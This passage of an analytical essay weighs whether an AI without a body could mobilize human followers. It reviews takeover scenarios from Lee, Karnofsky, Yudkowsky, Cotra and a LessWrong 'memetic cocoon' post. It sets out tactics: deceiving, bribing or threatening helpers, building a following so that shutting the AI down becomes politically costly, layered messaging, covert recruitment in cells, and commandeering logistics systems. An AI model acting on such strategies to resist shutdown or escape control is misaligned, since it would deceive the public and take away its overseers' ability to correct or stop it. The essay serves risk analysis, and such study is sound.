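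Support is also highly concentrated. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports that ten petitions in a later British set collected 30 percent of all signatures. In the published version of the petition-signing study, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017) found that a petition's fate is virtually set after a day or two. It may therefore have mattered a great deal that people with larger audiences promoted Q quickly. Bitcoin started with a handful of volunteers, which shows that a slower start is possible when people have something useful to work on.

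By these standards, #keep4o did well. Its main petition's 23,930 signatures would have put it in the top 1 percent of the British petitions tracked in 2013. But only thirty-odd people came to its vigil, so winning a devoted following of that size must be much less likely than getting that many signatures. A small following may be easier to sustain. *Why do people participate in small online communities?* (2021) found that most consistently active Reddit communities stay about the same size over time, typically with 10 to 1,000 participants a month.

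The low success rates may understate what a persistent organizer could do, because many people post a petition and never promote it. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. But one person's attempts are not independent, because they share the same weaknesses and compete for the same readers. Help with the writing may not change the odds much. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that when Change.org gave people an AI writing tool, the text of their petitions changed but the support they attracted did not improve.

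## Does lacking a body limit an AI's power to mobilize people?

Followers of Q and recruits of the Islamic State's online guides risked prison or death for people they had never met, so a leader's absence does not rule out devotion. Skeptics of takeover scenarios can accept this and still doubt that an AI could get enough help to threaten anyone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

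1. Controlling human societies takes physical power, such as armies, factories and power plants, and these need bodies to run them.
2. An AI without a body must therefore act through people.
3. People will not serve a figure who is never present, at least not in large numbers or at great cost to themselves.
4. So an AI without a body has little power.

The conclusion follows only if the third premise covers more than devotion. A woman who would never revere a chatbot might still deliver a package for one if it paid her, or if she did not know that a chatbot had placed the order.

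### What Timothy B. Lee has argued since 2023

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has defended the first two premises and probably the third. In a 2023 essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources" and that a hostile AI would start with none of these.

A reader objected that Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had already explained how AIs could get them. In reply, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. To build a robot army, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would figure out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before it could build the factory. Small secret workshops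 could make guns but not the heavy weapons needed for a global war. Lee granted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

Workers would be just as suspicious of a human billionaire with the same plan, so this objection is more about secrecy than about lacking a body. Lee similarly wrote that any non-state group attempting this would get noticed and stopped.

Another reader cited Pizzagate, January 6 and religion as evidence that people can get others to believe false things and act on them. An unidentified commenter, possibly Lee, replied that such movements consist mostly of true believers, that "the social experience of it is key," and that software might not be able to start one from scratch.

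The paper concedes that a bot let loose on a forum could easily have started QAnon, which undermines much of its argument. Q's followers created the social experience themselves by archiving and decoding the posts and recruiting one another, so a bot would have had to supply only the posts.

The clearest statement of the third premise is a reply, probably by Lee, to a reader's comment on another Understanding AI essay in late 2023. The writer ranks face-to-face conversation as the most persuasive kind, followed by phone calls and then text. Because an AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone in person, the writer argues, it would have a huge disadvantage in recruiting people.

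Around 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* when AI systems could keep themselves running if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI models can do, thought AI would more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and put his median at fifty years, so he thinks physical power will depend on people for a long time.

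He was less definite about whether people would serve an AI. He could imagine one running a whole society by telling people what to do through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He did not think people would put up with this, and he hoped they wouldn't. He did not repeat the claim about face-to-face contact.

### How an AI might get people to act for it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source for the opposite view. Karnofsky summarizes it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Bostrom imagines an AI that can manipulate human psychology, hack software around the world, make a fortune and design weapons that are cheap to build. Such an AI could easily find helpers, but only because Bostrom assumes it is far more capable than any person. Evidence about today's chatbots can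 hardly confirm or refute claims about such an AI.

Karnofsky argues that AIs would be dangerous even if they were only about as capable as people who work remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they would have no physical presence on Earth.

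In his account, the AIs recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well after the takeover. These allies rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters," which the authorities would struggle to spot because humans would be the legal owners. Most of these allies would be acting out of fear, ambition or ignorance, so few would be devoted followers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a scenario that needs even less help. An AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades or bribes one person to mix them. That person does not know an AI is involved. The mixture becomes the first stage of a microscopic factory, which leads to machines that kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly that superhuman AI would be fatal.

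Lee's general reply to scenarios that depend on rapid invention, which he made in Understanding AI, is that a million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, because no simulation captures every detail of the physical world. The disagreement is therefore about technology, specifically whether an AI could get such a factory right without years of testing. If it could, one bribed worker would be enough, and the AI would not need a movement.

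### The memetic cocoon

A movement matters much more in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a late 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread as people copy them from one another. The post describes an AI that understands people well, can talk to large numbers of them, and does not fully share their values. However, it can run only in a few large data centers, where people could shut it down, and it cannot quickly become much more capable.

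Such an AI would treat people as a threat for as long as they could switch it off. Trying to seize weapons or factories would be reckless, because people would switch it off if the attempt failed. It would do better to make many people want to keep it, by taking small steps that each gain some support without causing a backlash. Once shutting it down had become politically painful, it could pursue its own goals more openly.

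The writer expects the AI to give its message several layers of meaning, an idea borrowed from the political philosopher Leo Strauss. Believers would respond to its religious imagery. More skeptical supporters would see the imagery as a metaphor for a successful economic partnership between people and AI. The most hard-headed supporters would conclude that the AI was going to win anyway and they might as well help. They would have no reason to correct the believers, whose enthusiasm would be useful to them.

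Real movements contain both sincere believers and people who want money or influence, as the Taliban probably did while Mullah Omar's deputies were hiding his death. A movement around an AI could have a similar mix, and sincere believers might be a minority. The post is right that this is more plausible than millions of people becoming entranced by an AI.

The post explains less well how the movement would begin. Its main evidence that people are easy to win over is the spread of political ideologies in the past two or three centuries. But those ideologies had human organizers who could meet in person, and many other ideologies never caught on. A chatbot would also find it hard to keep up the layered message in private chats. If it told one person that it was divine and another that this was a useful fiction, the two could compare screenshots.

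The writer calls the scenario very uncertain and scores its conditions from zero to ten, where ten is most favorable to the AI. In late 2025, AI's long-term planning and its influence over people's beliefs each scored three. Companies' tolerance of manipulative AI scored four, down from six or seven because OpenAI had limited people's access to GPT-4o. How far any movement protected an AI from shutdown scored two.

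These scores are one person's impressions, but later events can support or contradict them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite a campaign by thousands of users, which supports the low score for protection. The campaign also shows that people can try to protect an AI that has no evident plan to make them do so.

The scenarios require very different amounts of devotion:

| Scenario | Who helps the AI | Why they help | Does it need devotion? |
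|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's laboratory worker | One person | A bribe or a false story | No |
| Karnofsky's headquarters | People with property, and perhaps some leaders | Deception, threats or promises | No, though it would help |
| The memetic cocoon | A large part of the public | Faith, profit or fear of losing | From a core of believers |
| Lee's society with earpieces | Tens of millions of workers | Lee gives no reason | Not necessarily |

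### Whether a dictator is a good comparison

*Memetic Judo #2* borrows Karl von Wendt's comparison with a dictator, which shows that the conclusion does not follow from the second premise alone. A president who has never fired a gun can start a war by giving an order, so someone who acts only through other people can still be very powerful.

The comparison with a dictator is less helpful for explaining how an AI would become powerful, because a dictator already has allies, police and a reputation. A soldier who considers disobeying expects other soldiers to arrest him, and they obey for the same reason. They don't need to love the dictator or to have met him, but each must believe that the others will carry out his orders. A chatbot without followers has nobody to send after a stranger who refuses its order to seize a bridge.

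Many dictators began building their following in person. Hitler won early supporters by speaking in Munich beer halls, and Napoleon commanded troops in battle before he ruled France. An AI could use a human front man to do this, but the followers would then be loyal to the front man, who could ignore the AI once he had them. Advisers have sometimes run governments through a ruler, but they too could lose their power if the ruler stopped listening.

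An AI might not need to win followers if it could give orders through an organization that already had workers. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse employees pack whatever items the system assigns, and that drivers follow directions from Google Maps. An AI that took over such systems could direct millions of people without their knowing that anything had changed. In Weber's terms, it would rely on the authority of an office, as a tax inspector does, rather than on charisma.

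Lee appears to have replied that he had trouble seeing how an AI would get from causing traffic jams to taking over the world. A warehouse worker who packs a toy drone would probably refuse to pack a bomb. But Lee's preferred remedy is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, which would make little sense unless an AI that controlled them could be dangerous.

Lee argued in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024) that people could keep the big decisions for themselves, much as a passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses the destination and lets the software steer. A reader replied that companies and armies with an AI in charge would beat those that waited for a human's approval. If the reader is right, competition could give AI systems more authority over people than they could win by preaching.

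### Which jobs still need people

The first two premises are largely true for now. Cotra guesses, and Lee agreed, that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, including those who mine the ore, repair the power lines and run the chip factories. Lee thinks robots may do 99 percent of many jobs and still need a person for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, that person has to be in Chile.

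Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful. Cotra mainly blames the software that controls them. Lee thinks their hands are much worse than human hands and that they break down too often. He recalled visiting a company whose sidewalk robots were already delivering lunches on a university campus. He expected to see them everywhere soon, but six years later they were still uncommon.

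In one version of the skeptical argument, given in *Memetic Judo #2*, this dependence makes people safe because an AI would not turn against those who maintain its servers and power supply. However, dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people working, not to leave them in charge. It also matters only if the AI is trying to survive. Malicious software can shut down a hospital's computers without anyone's help and does not need to survive afterward.

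Cotra thinks it is worth tracking how the number of people an AI needs changes over time. If it fell from tens of millions to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal. Lee does not expect thousands to be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. But if Cotra is right, a following too small to matter today could become dangerous without growing.

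### Whether people will serve someone they never see

Taken literally, the third premise is false, since the Islamic State's online guides recruited people they never met in person. It is closer to the truth as a claim about numbers, because the guides persuaded a few people at a time, and the unseen leaders with thousands of fighters had inherited armed organizations. No AI system discussed here has had an organized group of people who took serious risks on its orders.

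No study has directly tested whether text from current AI persuades less well than a conversation in person. The models that beat elite debaters competed against people who were also typing, and the participants were paid to listen. Another reader of Understanding AI said that nobody can persuade a stranger who does not want to listen, however strong the arguments are.

An AI no longer has to start with no friends. When a company updates a popular chatbot, the new model reaches hundreds of millions of people who already use the service, some of whom have confided in it for months. Few unknown prophets have started with people who had already sought out their company. A program that has escaped onto the internet and has to email strangers may still start with no friends.

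### Limits that a robot body would not remove

If every GPT-4o user had received a home robot with GPT-4o's personality, people might have grown even fonder of it, but most of its weaknesses as a leader would have remained.

OpenAI could still have changed the robots' character overnight, or switched them all off at once by retiring the model. An AI would be better protected if its developer had published its weights, or earned so much from attached users that it did not want to intervene. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* emphasizes this second possibility, because companies that have spent heavily on training a model will be tempted to tolerate whatever keeps people using it.

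The robots would also have had no common plan, since each customer gets a separate copy of the model, as Lee pointed out in Understanding AI in 2024. He thinks companies have a technical reason to keep it that way, because a single copy cannot make efficient use of all the world's computing power, just as sixty men cannot dig a hole in one second if one man needs sixty. Companies therefore get more value from running many copies for different customers, which limits how much power any one copy can gain.

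Lee also wrote that ChatGPT's personality reset at the start of every conversation. That became less true in 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. But having one user's past chats does not help a chatbot coordinate that user with other people.

Karnofsky worries that the copies might cooperate. If they had the same goal and could communicate, a separate copy in every home would be an advantage. They might act alike without communicating, as Spiral Personas did when they produced similar doctrines for users who had never met. But similar doctrines don't give followers a time and place to meet, so joint action would still require the copies to exchange messages or follow a signal they could all see.

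Rival AIs are another obstacle to an AI trying to mobilize people. Lee compares them to chess software, which beats any human player but not a human who has equally good software. In his example, a person who suspects that a chatbot is trying to take over asks Google's assistant how to defend herself. In a smaller, real case, a rival company's model led a user to question what ChatGPT had been saying about AI consciousness. But a second AI may not help if a devoted follower never consults it or if it is sycophantic and gives bad advice.

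In Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs would not help people if the AIs sided with one another. This is his main disagreement with Lee, and evidence about human followings cannot settle it. Lee expects AI systems to stay tools of their users, while Karnofsky asks what would happen if they didn't.

Companies and governments would also respond. Lee expects that if several employees of one company started getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company would soon tell its staff not to answer. Another commenter thought that people would quickly forget their political differences if they discovered an AI was plotting against them. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too and can still turn violent very quickly. An AI could recruit secretly to give the authorities less time to react, but it would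 then reach fewer people.

An AI could pay people to do many tasks without needing their devotion, since people already take jobs from AI agents through RentAHuman. A courier needs only a fee to carry a sealed box and doesn't have to know what it is for. A guard who opens a gate to armed intruders can see what he is doing, so he would need a much stronger reason, such as conviction, fear or an enormous bribe. Devoted followers would therefore be most useful to an AI for jobs that are dangerous and hard to disguise, such as work in Lee's imaginary weapons factory, where workers would eventually recognize what they were making.

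### Whether AI agents could run a long campaign

Building a movement takes months or years, and until recently AI agents lost track of much shorter tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about an hour.

Models can now complete much longer tasks. Suppose their horizon is 24 hours of work, or three working days, and doubles every four months. It would then reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in about eleven months, and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) in a little over two years. On those assumptions, the three out of ten that *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* gave AI planning in late 2025 would already be out of date, at least for technical work.

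An agent that can recognize a failure and try again may complete a campaign with many steps even if its attempts often fail. If ten tasks all had to succeed and each had a 50 percent chance, an agent with one attempt per task would complete all ten about once in a thousand tries. With up to five independent attempts at each task, it would complete them all about 73 percent of the time. Most steps in a campaign can be retried because a dull post or an unanswered email does little harm, but an agent cannot take back a leaked plan.

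Much of the work also consists of small jobs that take minutes, such as answering a worried follower or booking a room, and an agent can use notes to pick up where it left off. The length of a campaign is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that AI agents could run one.

Recruiting people may still be harder for an agent than writing software, because it can test a program but can't easily tell whether a follower who promises to come will turn up. The AI Village's later agents were more capable but attracted fewer people, partly for reasons that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as their lost novelty.

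### How many people a small rate would produce

Even if only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's users become devoted to it, that can be a lot of people if it has enough users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 0.1 percent of them become attached to it. That is 100,000 people. If 1 percent of those would make some sacrifice for it, that is 1,000 people.

None of these rates comes from a measurement, and the result depends heavily on them:

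| Share of users who become attached | 0.1% of them act | 1% of them act | 10% of them act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (10,000 people) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% (100,000 people) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% (1,000,000 people) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The answer also depends on what counts as a sacrifice. The GPT-4o campaign drew one person to its vigil for every 800 signatures. At that rate, 100,000 attached users would produce about 125 people willing to spend an evening outside an office. QAnon had one alleged offender for every 180,000 self-described believers. At that rate, 100,000 users would probably include no one who broke the law, and a million would include five or six.

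Both comparisons could underestimate how many people an AI could mobilize if it tried. Q never ordered an attack, and GPT-4o does not seem to have asked anyone to hold a vigil. An AI that spent weeks encouraging its most attached users to act might mobilize more people. It might also frighten some of those users away, since people say they like chatbots partly because chatbots ask for nothing in return.

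A thousand people who would each make a serious sacrifice could still cause a lot of harm separately, but they would not be an organization. If they lived in a thousand different towns, no two could carry a heavy box together. They would not know one another's names or skills, and nobody would be responsible for replacing those who quit. Few would have access to anything important. If one adult in 10,000 worked somewhere that a hostile AI wanted to get into, the chance that at least one of the thousand worked in such a place would be only about 10 percent.

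An AI could do some of the organizing itself. Talking to 1,000 followers for half an hour each day would take 500 hours a day, which no human leader could manage but many copies of a model could. If the copies shared what they learned, they could introduce followers who lived near one another and give each a suitable task. Those introductions would begin to build the friendships between followers that private conversations with a persona don't provide.

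But the AI would have to tell people what it wanted, and any of them could report it. If each of 1,000 followers had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 23,000. Human conspirators reduce this danger by forming small cells whose members cannot identify the rest. Cells would do less to protect the AI than to protect its followers, because a report from any cell could lead investigators to the same model. The company running the model might ignore one strange complaint, but if it took the complaint seriously, it could cut off all 1,000 followers at once.
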